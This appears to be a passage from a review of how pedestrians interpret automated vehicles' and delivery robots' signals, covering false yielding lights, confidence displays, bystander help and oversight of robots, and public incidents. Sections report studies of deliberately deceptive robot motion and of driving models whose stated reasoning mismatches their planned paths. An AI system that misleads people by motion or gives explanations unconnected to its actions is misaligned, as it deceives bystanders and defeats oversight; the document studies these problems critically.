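The pulsing light raised willingness to cross by 1.8 to 1.9 points when it was true and by 1.7 to 1.9 points when it was false. Participants found the bus more threatening than the car, but a false light on the bus raised their willingness to cross just as much.

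People still paid attention to the vehicle's motion. They were about two points less willing to cross when it wasn't braking, whichever light it had. They seem to have added the evidence from the light and the motion together, when the lack of braking should have made them discount the light.

Lau and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Dey and colleagues that used a more realistic vehicle. When the vehicle's motion and light conflicted, people relied mainly on the motion. Videos may make speed harder to judge, and rating one's willingness to cross is much less risky than crossing. A false light may therefore have less effect on a street, but the Leeds experiment shows that it can also affect people who are actually walking.

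### Telling better judgement from less caution

People often cross sooner and feel safer when a car has a signal, but this doesn't show that they are safer, because both effects would also appear if the signal had made them less careful. *Study in the Hi-Drive project* (2025), a summary from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports both effects under a heading which states that pulsing lights promote trust and safety.

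Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two explanations. In this theory, each approaching car gives a pedestrian an impression of how likely it is to stop. Yielding cars usually give a stronger impression than non-yielding ones, but the impressions overlap somewhat. The pedestrian crosses if the impression is strong enough.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of car. It measures judgement. The criterion, c, is how strong the impression must be before the pedestrian crosses, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A higher criterion means more caution. The formulas are:

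d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

H is the share of yielding cars that people cross in front of, and F is the share of non-yielding cars they cross in front of. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Cross before yielding cars | Cross before non-yielding cars | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
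| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No light | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Light that reduces caution | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Light that improves judgement | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |

With the light in the second row, people are more willing to cross but no better at telling yielding cars from non-yielding ones than they were without a light. With the light in the third row, they cross in front of just as many yielding cars without taking more risks with non-yielding ones.

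The two lights have the same figure for yielding cars. An experiment in which every car yields, like Colley and colleagues' study of cyan light bands, would therefore show the same improvement with either light.

If 10 out of every 1,000 cars fail to yield, the light that reduces caution leads to 297 more crossings in front of yielding cars and two or three more in front of cars that aren't going to stop. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often those cars could still brake in time. Some loss of caution may be reasonable, since pedestrians gain little by waiting for a car that almost always stops. Pedestrians with calibrated trust would lower their criterion for crossing as cars became more reliable.

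Lau and colleagues' results are consistent with the light reducing caution. The pulsing light made people more willing to cross whether or not the vehicle braked, and braking had about the same effect with the light as without it. The light couldn't have improved their judgement, because it appeared equally often on vehicles that braked and vehicles that didn't.

### A true signal meant for someone else

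A signal can mislead people even when nothing is broken. A car may slow down and signal because of another pedestrian or traffic ahead, and someone at the kerb may think it is stopping for them.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested this with 30 people in virtual reality. Participants stood beside a one-lane road, with cars queueing at a red light to their left. Two more cars approached from the right, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. The second car always slowed down, and in 80% of trials it stopped for the participant. In the rest, it braked more gently, reached the crossing point at about 17 miles per hour and drove on to join the queue.

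The car had either no signal, a pulsing cyan light band or flashing headlights. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go first, although this goes against the Highway Code. The researchers didn't explain either signal to the participants. They excluded one person whom the car hit in nearly every trial in which it didn't stop. The others had 14 collisions, of which 11 happened with the flashing headlights, two with no signal and one with the light band. Five people accounted for all 14.

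The same share of people, 57%, crossed in front of the car that was joining the queue with the headlights as with no signal. Most of them set off immediately, while the car was about 40 metres away. The headlights mainly affected those who had hesitated. The next table shows the share of trials in which people set off while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away. Its last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to these shares.

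| Signal | Car yielding | Car joining the queue | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 11% | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Light band | 21% | 7% | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The calculation is rough because it pools different people and leaves out crossings at other distances, but it suggests that the headlights mostly made people less cautious. People judged poorly in all three conditions, though they crossed at least about twice as often when the car was yielding, so they could tell something from how it braked.

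The unfamiliar light band had little effect, probably because nobody had told participants what it meant, whereas the Leeds participants who followed a false light had been told. The better people understand a signal, the more likely it is to mislead them when something goes wrong.

People did become more careful. Nine of the 11 collisions with a car flashing its headlights happened the first or second time in a block that the car didn't stop. Over the trials, people also waited longer before crossing in front of a yielding car with flashing headlights. Lee and colleagues conclude that participants learned to rely more on the car's motion. Participants had six chances to learn this within about 15 minutes, far more than most pedestrians will get.

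Misdirected signals are a problem for the recommendation that cars should describe their own behaviour. One of the two signals in *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* meant "I am braking", and the other meant "I intend to yield to you". Participants repeatedly took the braking signal to mean that the car would yield to them when it was slowing down for another reason. Checking the signal against the car's speed wouldn't have helped, because the car was braking and participants were mistaken about why.

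### Displaying how sure the car is

A car might prevent some of these mistakes by showing how confident it is. Luo, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) with 26 people in virtual reality, on a dark street with no crossing. In some trials, a screen on the front of the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In others, the car instead slowed down, sped up and slowed down again, gently to suggest high confidence and more erratically to suggest low confidence. In every trial, it stopped and projected a green crossing onto the road.

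Participants trusted the car more and felt safer with the screen than with the uneven braking. Their trust and sense of safety were also higher when the car signalled high confidence. One participant said they would cross at 90% confidence and wait at 20%, while others wanted 100% before crossing.

This shows that the display changed trust, but not that it made trust better calibrated. The only car that failed to yield appeared in a practice session, before participants had seen any of the displays. In the experiment, the car stopped as reliably at 20% as at 90%, so participants who trusted it less at 20% were responding to a number unrelated to the car's behaviour. A test of calibration would need a car that failed more often when it displayed low confidence, and would check whether people held back in those trials.

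Another problem with comparing the screen and the motion is that the car always braked smoothly when it used the screen, which may have made people trust it more. Even when the screen showed 20%, they thought the car seemed more confident than when it braked unevenly.

Some people also misunderstood the display. Four thought the percentage was the car's battery level, and one at first took the screen for an advertisement. Seven people recognised the uneven braking as hesitation or uncertainty, but three thought the system had an error and three thought the car was changing its mind.

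A percentage would be difficult to use on real cars even if everyone understood it. A car that was right only 90% of the time about whether it would stop would be far too dangerous for public roads. On a safe enough car, the accurate figure would nearly always be close to 100%, and pedestrians would soon stop reading it. Like the robot with the flip-open lenses, the car also couldn't display uncertainty about someone it had failed to detect.

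Luo and colleagues also describe two online studies in which Cumbal and colleagues (2025) tested confidence displays on delivery robots. The displays made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures, and people disagreed about whether they were useful. Luo and colleagues suggest that such displays matter more when the stakes are higher. That may be true, but neither project shows that the displays help people catch errors.

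### A signal that stays off

The most promising remedy is for people to notice when a signal is missing. Faas and colleagues (2021) compared a car that showed only a status signal with one that also showed an intent signal when it was going to yield. Luo and colleagues explain that if the status signal is on but the intent signal doesn't appear, this warns the pedestrian that the car may have misjudged the situation. When the car failed to yield in the video-based test, people tested with the two-signal car were less likely to collide with it than people tested with the status-only car. The intent signal seems to have helped people judge when not to rely on the car.

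*Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* supports this. When a vehicle failed to yield, its signal stayed off, which drew people's attention to the failure. This happened with both the braking signal and the yielding signal.

A missing signal could reveal that a car has failed to detect someone, just as a missing early lane change could. A pedestrian who expects the signal can stay on the kerb without judging the car's speed. The method fails if the signal comes on by mistake, as it did at Leeds, or if the car is signalling to someone else. It also requires nearly every car to have the signal. In the Leeds experiment, a car without the light yielded a third of the time, so a missing light was only weak evidence of danger, and it would be weaker evidence on a street full of ordinary cars.

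Pedestrians would also have to know how signals can mislead them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people that a light may be meant for another pedestrian, and Holländer and colleagues want people to learn that displays can fail. Neither group tested such training.

People can also learn to rely less on signals that are often wrong. Lee and colleagues' traffic-light study cites research by Sheppard and colleagues on drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are less reliable than in Britain. Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how other cars moved, while British drivers relied heavily on the indicators.

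## Motion and signals designed to mislead

A legible path raises the probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal, and the same method can be used to deceive the observer by choosing a path that lowers it. In the earlier worked example, a robot heading for the right-hand goal raised that probability to 0.80 by swinging right through (2,2). If it swings left through (−2,2) instead, the probability at that point is 0.20.

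The deceptive path is the longest, at 6.4 metres, because the robot has to come back from the wrong side. The legible path is 5.1 metres and the straight one is 4.1. A delivery robot at full speed would take only about a second longer on the deceptive path than on the straight one.

### Experiments with deceptive paths

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) first asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. In 67% of cases, they exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. In other cases, they switched back and forth between the goals or kept to the middle for as long as possible. The researchers made their planner produce all three kinds of path by changing what it maximised.

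When 313 people watched parts of these paths online, exaggeration towards the wrong goal fooled them most. The path down the middle should have left them undecided, but a surprising number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" going to one goal or the other.

In another online test, 120 people watched a robot arm head for one bottle and then turn towards the other. Several found an innocent explanation for the turn, such as the arm getting into the correct position to grasp the bottle.

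Twelve people then played a game against the robot in person. They had to guess which of two bottles it would take and grab that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, seven people thought it had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because it needed to stretch.

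People rated the robot as significantly less trustworthy after the deception, and as a more skilled opponent. Trust seemed to fall more among people who thought the deception was intentional, but these groups are too small to establish that. One person who thought it was intentional trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules.

Nearly half the players didn't think the deception was deliberate, even though the game gave them reason to expect tricks and the researchers asked them directly whether the robot had seemed to go for the other bottle. A bystander on a pavement, with no reason to expect a trick, would probably be even more likely to attribute a misleading movement to the machine's mechanics.

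### Deceiving the same person repeatedly

If a robot with two possible goals always moves towards the wrong one, an observer soon learns to choose the other. Dragan and colleagues treated repeated deception as a game in which the person gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. If the robot deceives with probability p, a person who always believes it scores 1 − 2p on average, and one who always disbelieves it scores 2p − 1. At p = 0.5 both average zero, so neither strategy beats random guessing.

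In one experiment, 51 people each watched six robot movements and learned the true goal after every one. The exaggerated deceptive path fooled everyone the first time but far fewer people by the sixth. A robot that deceived people the first time and then mixed deceptive and legible paths caused significantly more wrong guesses overall. People kept trusting its movements, apparently because some of them showed the true goal.

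A signal that is occasionally false may therefore be more dangerous to bystanders than one that is usually false. The people in this experiment also got immediate feedback, whereas a pedestrian passing a robot may never find out where it was going.

### Where exaggeration stops being honest

Exaggeration isn't deceptive in itself. Dragan notes that people exaggerate their movements when they work together, even though they find each other's ordinary movements perfectly predictable. A robot that veers right to show that it will pass on the right does much the same, and gives the observer a more accurate belief.

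Exaggerated motion stops being good communication when it makes people believe something false. The false belief can be about the robot's certainty rather than its destination. Suppose a robot's software only slightly favours passing on the right, but the robot veers sharply that way. An oncoming walker will think the decision is firm and may step the other way just as the robot changes course.

Dragan suggests that a robot could use the model of deception to avoid misleading people by accident, since it can calculate how misleading a path would be. But the calculation depends on how accurately the robot models the observer. In the experiment with 313 people, the exaggerated and ambiguous paths fooled more people than the model had predicted, so a robot relying on the model might underestimate how misleading its movements are.

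### Four ways to mislead a bystander

Researchers who study planning often treat revealing and hiding a goal as one problem. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) puts legible and predictable behaviour in the same taxonomy as work on privacy and security, in which an agent tries to hide its intentions. Hiding a goal can be reasonable, for example if a delivery robot conceals its destination so that thieves can't wait there.

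Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, offers a definition that separates such behaviour from mere error. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal, and this serves some ulterior end, which may belong to a third party such as the manufacturer. Danaher distinguishes three kinds:

- **External state deception** misleads people about the world outside the robot.
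- **Superficial state deception** suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that it has.

AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study of how people reacted to the three kinds of deception by robots in medical, cleaning and retail jobs. The study found that people accepted some lies more than others.

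The categories don't match a bystander's problems exactly. The table applies them to four cases that matter on a street.

| What misleads the bystander | Example | Kind of deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot shows a false goal | An arm heads for one bottle and takes the other | Superficial, and hidden because it conceals the real goal |
| The robot hides its goal | A robot stays midway between two doors until the last moment | Hidden |
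| The robot shows its true goal but not a fault | A robot drives openly towards a bike lane after its sensors have missed a cyclist | Usually none |
| A face or voice overstates the robot's abilities | A robot has painted eyes that can't see | Superficial |

The third case usually isn't deception, because nobody gains from the misunderstanding and the robot has no record of the cyclist to conceal. It would be deception if a company knew that its robots often missed cyclists at dusk and gave them a reassuring display anyway. A bystander would see the same thing in both cases, so definitions that depend on motive are more useful for assigning blame than for spotting danger.

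### Faces that promise too much

Danaher argues that superficial signals usually aren't deceptive. People can't observe anyone else's inner states directly, so behaviour is their best evidence about both robots and other people. Painted eyes alone shouldn't convince people that a robot can see, but they have good reason to believe it can if its gaze also follows them around the room and it can describe their clothes. On this view, people can correct for a misleading signal by looking at more of the robot's behaviour.

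That is reasonable advice for someone who lives with a robot, but a passer-by sees one for only a few seconds. The robot's eyes may be most of the evidence they get, and those eyes may be unrelated to the sensors that detect people.

Danaher is more worried about robots that conceal an ability, such as one that looks away while a hidden camera keeps recording. He calls this betrayal. Superficial deception, in which a robot signals an ability or state it lacks, may matter more for oversight, because a pedestrian who wrongly believes that a robot has seen them may step in front of it.

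Pagliarani and colleagues say that a robot's appearance can raise trust before the robot has done anything to earn it. Cute robot faces seem more trustworthy, and people who have seen more fictional robots expect more of real ones. They also cite an experiment in which people carried out irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable.

They recommend matching a robot's appearance to its abilities and using shared signals for limitations, standardised like traffic signals, so that what people learn from one robot applies to the next. But a friendly face helps to sell a robot and showing its weaknesses probably doesn't, so companies have a commercial reason to do the opposite.

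### Signals that are harder to fake

A lamp is easy to switch on whether its message is true or false, but braking physically changes what the car can do next. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour and could stop in 15 metres in an emergency. If it brakes gently for one second and slows by 3 metres per second, it could then stop in 9 metres. The braking has made the car less dangerous, even if the driver or software never meant to yield.

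A braking car may not give way. It can speed up again, as the one with the hidden driver at Stanford did, or it may be slowing down for another reason, such as a queue ahead. Braking becomes a more reliable sign that the car will give way as it gets closer to a standstill.

Deceptive motion is also less efficient. Dragan and colleagues note that, with two possible goals, deception takes more extra energy in scenes where legible motion is easier. Their remark concerns the geometry of paths, and the inefficiency is too small to deter anyone with much to gain. For example, the detour at the start of this section delays a delivery robot by one second.

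People seem to best understand the signals that are easiest to fake. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked them to predict what it would do next. The table gives the approximate share of correct predictions.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
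| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Some videos contained conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. People trusted the robot to move safely only slightly less in these videos, and trust didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions. Yet such a contradiction is one of the few warnings a bystander can get. The video format may have favoured text, since the researchers enlarged the display and nobody had to read it while walking.

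### People who control the robot out of sight

A robot can also mislead people about who is controlling it. Danaher compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which one man writes love letters to a woman and another passes them off as his own. On his account, people should ask whose motives any robot's signals serve.

The Stanford experiments with a driver disguised as a car seat show how easily people can mistake human control for autonomy. A delivery robot's remote operator needs no disguise, because the robot has no driver's seat where people would expect to see someone. There is little direct evidence on how often pedestrians make this mistake with delivery robots.

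A mistake about who controls a robot could affect oversight. Someone who thinks only software controls the robot may not wave at the camera, although an operator might see them and stop the robot. Someone who assumes an operator is watching may leave a problem to that person when nobody is there.

### When a learned model explains its own driving

A conventional planner stores the robot's goal explicitly in its software, so an engineer can connect a lamp or display to it. Many newer robots instead use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements and may not store the goal explicitly. Some of these networks, known as vision-language-action models, also output their reasoning as text before they produce a path. A car could show this text to pedestrians, but the text would be useful only if it matched what the car then did.

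*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) measured this match on about 20,000 recorded driving scenes from Germany. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each planned path fitted the manoeuvre that the driving model had stated, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 83 of 94 test cases. After ordinary training on examples, the path fitted the stated manoeuvre in 60% of scenes. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 74%. Training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 83%, with path errors only about 4% larger than after training for accuracy alone.

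If a car displayed those stated manoeuvres, even the best version would be wrong about one time in six. The mismatches can also be dangerous. The researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one case, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. A display based on either text would have failed in the same way as the false yielding light at Leeds.

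The model trained for consistency produced both suitable reasoning and a suitable path in 7.6% of the hazard scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is roughly five scenes versus three, which is too small to show that the training helped with hazards. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, which may partly explain why they all did badly.

### A matching explanation may still not be the reason

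A robot's written explanation can match its path without influencing it. A model might choose the path through some other process and write a plausible explanation alongside it. The explanation could then stop matching the path in an unfamiliar situation, when a bystander would most need it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested for this by editing the text. For example, they could replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the way was clear, then let the model plan a path from the edited version. Any change in wording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

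effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

Across four driving models, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking out the cameras. The researchers also erased objects that the models had named as reasons for their actions and ran the models again. Overall, they found only a weak connection between the reasoning and the driving.

An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion by changing what models received. Removing the written reasoning barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The study proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't determine the plan. Manalu and colleagues point out that the experiment compared differently trained models, so it couldn't show whether a particular model's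 path depended on its own text. Their edits test this more directly.

Robot arms can fail in the opposite way, with a correct plan but the wrong movement. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the written plan is to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a related problem in commercial robots that make movements nobody requested, for example because the system has mistaken text about an action for a command.

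Wu and colleagues propose a check before the robot moves. Their system generates up to ten possible sequences of movements, simulates the result of each, and uses a separate AI model to assess whether the result fulfils the written plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. In simulated tasks with an unfamiliar background and camera angle, this raised the success rate to 45%, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. The check would be harder on a street, because the system would also have to predict how people move.

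For a car or delivery robot, it may be simpler to base the display on the planned path rather than the written reasoning. A yielding light could come on only if the path brings the car to a stop before the crossing. The light would match the plan when it came on, although the car might still change its plan a moment later. It would also stay off when the car had failed to detect a pedestrian and planned to drive on.

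## What people do around delivery robots on pavements

Unlike participants in an experiment, who know there will be a robot to watch, people on a pavement are shopping, working or talking on the phone when one turns up. They may coordinate with it by moving aside, help it finish what it was doing, or correct it by getting it to do something else. Only correction counts as oversight, and field studies have recorded very little of it.

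### Who moves aside

The most detailed count comes from Northern Arizona University, where Starship Technologies has run delivery robots since 2019. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues fixed cameras to poles at ten campus sites for five days and reviewed 187 hours of video. *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022) reports 201 encounters in which a person and a robot crossed the same spot within about five seconds of each other, excluding people who had approached the robot on purpose. Of these, 169 involved pedestrians and 23 involved cyclists.

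In 40 encounters the gap was 1.5 seconds or less, which the researchers classed as a dangerous conflict. That label may be too strong, because the threshold comes from research on ordinary traffic and these robots travel at four miles per hour. But in 12 of them the gap was zero, meaning the robot and the person collided or part of the person's body was directly above the robot.

The table shows how many pedestrians took evasive action, such as swerving or slowing down.

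| Gap | Robot crossed first | Pedestrian crossed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 seconds or less | 14 of 28 (50%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| More than 1.5, up to 3 seconds | 22 of 36 (61%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| More than 3 seconds | 21 of 31 (68%) | 31 of 46 (67%) |

Overall, two thirds of the pedestrians took evasive action, and nearly all of those swerved. The published averages imply that the robots stopped completely in roughly a third of encounters, which pedestrians and cyclists did only three times. In at least as many encounters the robots took no evasive action, and they seldom swerved, so it was mostly people who went round the robots.

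When a robot crossed closely in front of pedestrians, half of them did nothing. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that some hadn't noticed it, while others could see that it was already avoiding them or would miss. The way they measured the gap also explains part of the pattern, because slowing down lengthens the gap, so an encounter in which the pedestrian slowed down was less likely to count as close. Any pedestrians who hadn't noticed the robot couldn't have judged whether it was making a mistake.

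In a much smaller study, *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) observed 25 encounters with Serve Robotics' robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven pedestrians veered, five stopped or slowed down, and nine showed no clear reaction. (Marohn later describes 64% of reactions as neutral, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.) Some people stepped aside even when they had plenty of room. All of this was coordination, as was most of what Pelikan and colleagues filmed in Milton Keynes and Northampton, where people rarely paid the robots much attention.

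Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul, walking alongside delivery robots that had been operating there for more than a year. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely yielded. When someone was in the way, the robots sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying the words in the paper's title. In the busier district, few people looked down far enough to see a knee-high machine, so there were many near-collisions and last-moment dodges. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial because their paper mainly introduces a research method.

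Watching from the robot's side, they also noticed that it made these sounds only for people and stayed silent when a banner, a parcel, a dog or another robot blocked the path. This is sensible, since a parcel can't move itself, but it means the robot's main signal was a request for someone else to solve its problem. The signal would have been the same if the robot had been on the wrong route.

### Whether making room is unpaid work

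Pelikan and colleagues call what people do for the robots "accommodation work". On their account, strangers make part of each delivery possible by moving bags, trolleys and themselves out of the way. The company benefits from this work, for which the strangers usually get nothing.

One objection is that people constantly make room for each other, and that isn't usually called labour. None of these studies measured how often the same pedestrians would have swerved for another person or a pram, so they can't show that people make way for robots more often.

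But robots often don't return the favour when people make way for them, as another person usually would. When the window cleaner in Pelikan and colleagues' video stopped work to let a robot through, it seemed to slow down, where a person would probably have hurried. The cleaner told it to "hurry up" and gave it a little kick. A clip showing only the kick would look like vandalism, even though the cleaner had been accommodating the robot for some time.

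The case for calling it work is stronger when people do a job that an employee would otherwise have to do. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot of Kiwibot's delivery robots in Pittsburgh. The researchers watched the robots for 25 hours over 16 sessions between June and December 2021, and interviewed eight pedestrians. The robots kept getting stuck on broken paving and other obstacles. Sometimes a Kiwibot employee freed them, and sometimes a passer-by did it first.

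Residents placed only nine orders during the pilot. Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters with pedestrians, and the robots carried nothing on those trips. One woman watched a robot repeatedly turn back from a vacuum hose lying across the pavement and said, "I bet someone is missing their delivery," though almost certainly nobody was. A construction worker lifted the hose to let through a robot that was probably empty.

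People often enjoyed helping. One woman lifted a robot out of a crack, patted it and walked off smiling to herself. Their enjoyment doesn't settle whether a company should rely on this help. Weinberg and colleagues mention earlier research on robots stuck in snow in Estonia, where some people complained on social media that pedestrians were giving the company free labour.

Goodwill also depends on how busy people are. Office workers in Seoul grumbled that a robot was in the way as they went to lunch, then patted it on the way back. Pelikan and colleagues warn that "accommodation does not imply acceptance", so a company can't treat people making way for its robots as evidence that residents want them there.

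Most of the apparent cooperation in these studies is therefore people accommodating robots and getting nothing in return. "Labour" seems too strong for half a step to the side. It fits better when people rescue a robot, have to make room every day because they work on the street, or use a wheelchair and need real effort to move aside.

### Helping is different from correcting

Videos that people post online show more active responses. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) analysed 117 TikTok videos and 2,067 comments. The search terms included "lost" and "why", so the robots in the sample run into trouble far more often than they would on an ordinary day. Many of the people in the videos were also filming or knew that someone was filming them.

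Twenty people changed their path to make way for a robot and eight stopped. People helped in 13 of the 14 cases where a robot couldn't continue on its own, for example by pushing it, moving an obstacle or pressing the button at a crossing. Another 11 people tried to direct a robot with words or gestures because it wasn't moving or had gone somewhere it shouldn't. In one clip, someone tried to get a robot out of a marching band, which is the clearest attempt at correction in any of these field studies. The person didn't need to know anything about the robot's software to see that it was in the wrong place.

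Helping a robot can look like correcting it, but someone who helps usually takes the robot's goal for granted. A person who presses the crossing button for a robot assumes it should cross. If the robot is going the wrong way, their help makes the error worse.

The robots' signals encouraged help of this kind. Near the end of the Pittsburgh pilot, a robot fell into a grate, sounded a siren and displayed the words "HELP ME". A woman on the phone walked straight over, read the screen and nudged the robot free with her foot. The display then changed to "THANK YOU", and she took a picture. She could tell from the signals what the robot needed, but not whether it should have been there.

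To judge a robot's behaviour, people would need to know what it was for. Pedestrians in Pittsburgh told each other that the robots carried pizza or post. A code on top of each robot linked to a city web page about the pilot, but the researchers never saw anyone scan it. Scanning it would have meant standing over a stopped robot. Yet one construction worker noticed, just by being there, that a robot had gone up and down the street all day without making a delivery. He was probably right, since the trips were simulated. His colleagues asked who was controlling the robot and how many robots there were, but got no answer.

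People also misread robots that stopped. In one TikTok video, a robot halted with nothing visible in front of it, and the person filming said, "It sees me, so it stopped". Yu and colleagues consider this explanation mistaken, although they had no access to the robot's data. In another clip, a driver reversed to make room for a robot that was only waiting at a junction. A signal that the robot was waiting would have improved coordination by saving the driver the trouble, but it would not have made anyone better at spotting errors.

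Some people were hostile to the robots. The Pittsburgh pilot recorded 17 incidents, including seven in which people kicked a robot and three in which they flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. Such acts can change what a robot does, but nothing in the record suggests that these people had detected a fault.

### The robot with a question

The robot with flip-open lenses came closer to inviting oversight, because it asked passers-by for a judgement. Yu and colleagues tested it at three places on the University of Sydney campus. They built a white box on wheels, labelled it "on delivery" and drove it by remote control up to a puddle with leaves in it. Reflections in a puddle can confuse a robot's vision system, but this one was safe to cross.

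When the lenses opened, the screen behind them showed the puddle highlighted in colour, a description of the problem and a request for help. A hidden researcher listened to the answer and chose the next text, while another controlled the robot's movements.

Because so few people stopped, the researchers added a flagpole that could wave, rotate and nod. Later they added a two-note beep. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from their foot traffic counts, which they based on 15 minutes of video at each site.

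| Site | Version | Hours | Times people helped | Per 1,000 passers-by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavement by a faculty building | Lenses | 3.5 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Pavement by a faculty building | Lenses and flag | 3 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Main path from public transport | Lenses and flag | 2.5 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Main path from public transport | Lenses, flag and beep | 3 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Courtyard | Lenses and flag | 3.5 | 5 | 4.8 |

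People helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours, while roughly 13,000 walked by. Seventeen of those times involved groups, so more than 29 people helped. The flag made no visible difference at the one site where the researchers tested the robot with and without it. The beep made more people glance at the robot, including some who had been looking at their phones, but it didn't significantly increase the number who helped. The location mattered much more than either signal.

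The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. A few mistook the waving flag for a greeting or the beep for a warning not to bump into the robot.

The other nine understood that the robot was in difficulty but left it alone. Five said it was someone else's property, and three felt unqualified to intervene. Making the robot easier to read wouldn't have helped these people, who needed to know that they were allowed to act. Other passers-by looked around for whoever was in charge.

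Those who did stop handled the task well. In 27 of the 29 cases they read the screen, and in the other two they worked out the problem from the scene. They often checked the puddle before answering. Most told the robot it could go on, while a few cleared the leaves or pushed the robot forward.

However, the researchers never put the robot in front of something it shouldn't cross, so "go on" was always the right answer, and the study can't show whether people would have told it to stop.

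Ten people said they trusted the robot more after the encounter, six reported no real change and one trusted it less. Some thought it was intelligent of the robot to recognise its limits, and others believed it would learn from their answer. When it moved off after getting advice, people said things like "Oh, it understands!", but one researcher had understood them and another was driving. Their trust rose partly because they believed the robot had abilities that it didn't have.

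Some people also felt safer because they had some control over the robot, which is a better reason for trust if the control is real. Yu and colleagues think bystanders could help resolve such doubts, which companies now usually pass to remote supervisors. But they warn that bystanders may give bad advice and that asking them for help could unfairly burden the public.

### Three robots that went wrong in public

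A Serve Robotics delivery robot crossed police tape on September 13, 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* page. Onlookers could see where it was heading, but they could not tell whether its software had recognised the tape or whether a remote operator was driving it with police permission.

Showing the robot's direction more clearly would have added nothing. Showing that it was uncertain might have helped, because it hesitated before it went in and someone could have told it to stay out. The TikTok study lists this scene among those where people tried to direct a robot, but doesn't specify whether they wanted it to leave or keep going. This matters because a robot that obeyed every bystander could also obey one who waved it into a crime scene.

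The bystander who notices a problem with a robot can also be the person in its way. On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding home on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path. He filmed it as it braked and the two collided. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, he says the robot cut him off and stopped, causing his scooter to hit it, and then backed into him.

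Serve gave a different account, telling Inside Edition for *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) that the robot had come to a full stop "after attempting to cede the right of way". *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, an online news summary from Particle.news, reports that Serve denied that the robot had reversed and said that it had misjudged what Chaney would do. It also reports that Serve promised technical improvements and a council to gather advice from disabled people.

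If Serve is right, the robot was trying to let Chaney pass, but to him it seemed to keep blocking his way. An early signal that it was pulling over might have helped him choose a side. But if the software kept changing its prediction of his path, the robot's plan would have kept changing too, making each signal out of date almost at once. A message inviting him to go first would have been useless while the robot was stopped in front of his scooter. Stopping well away from him and staying there would have been simpler.

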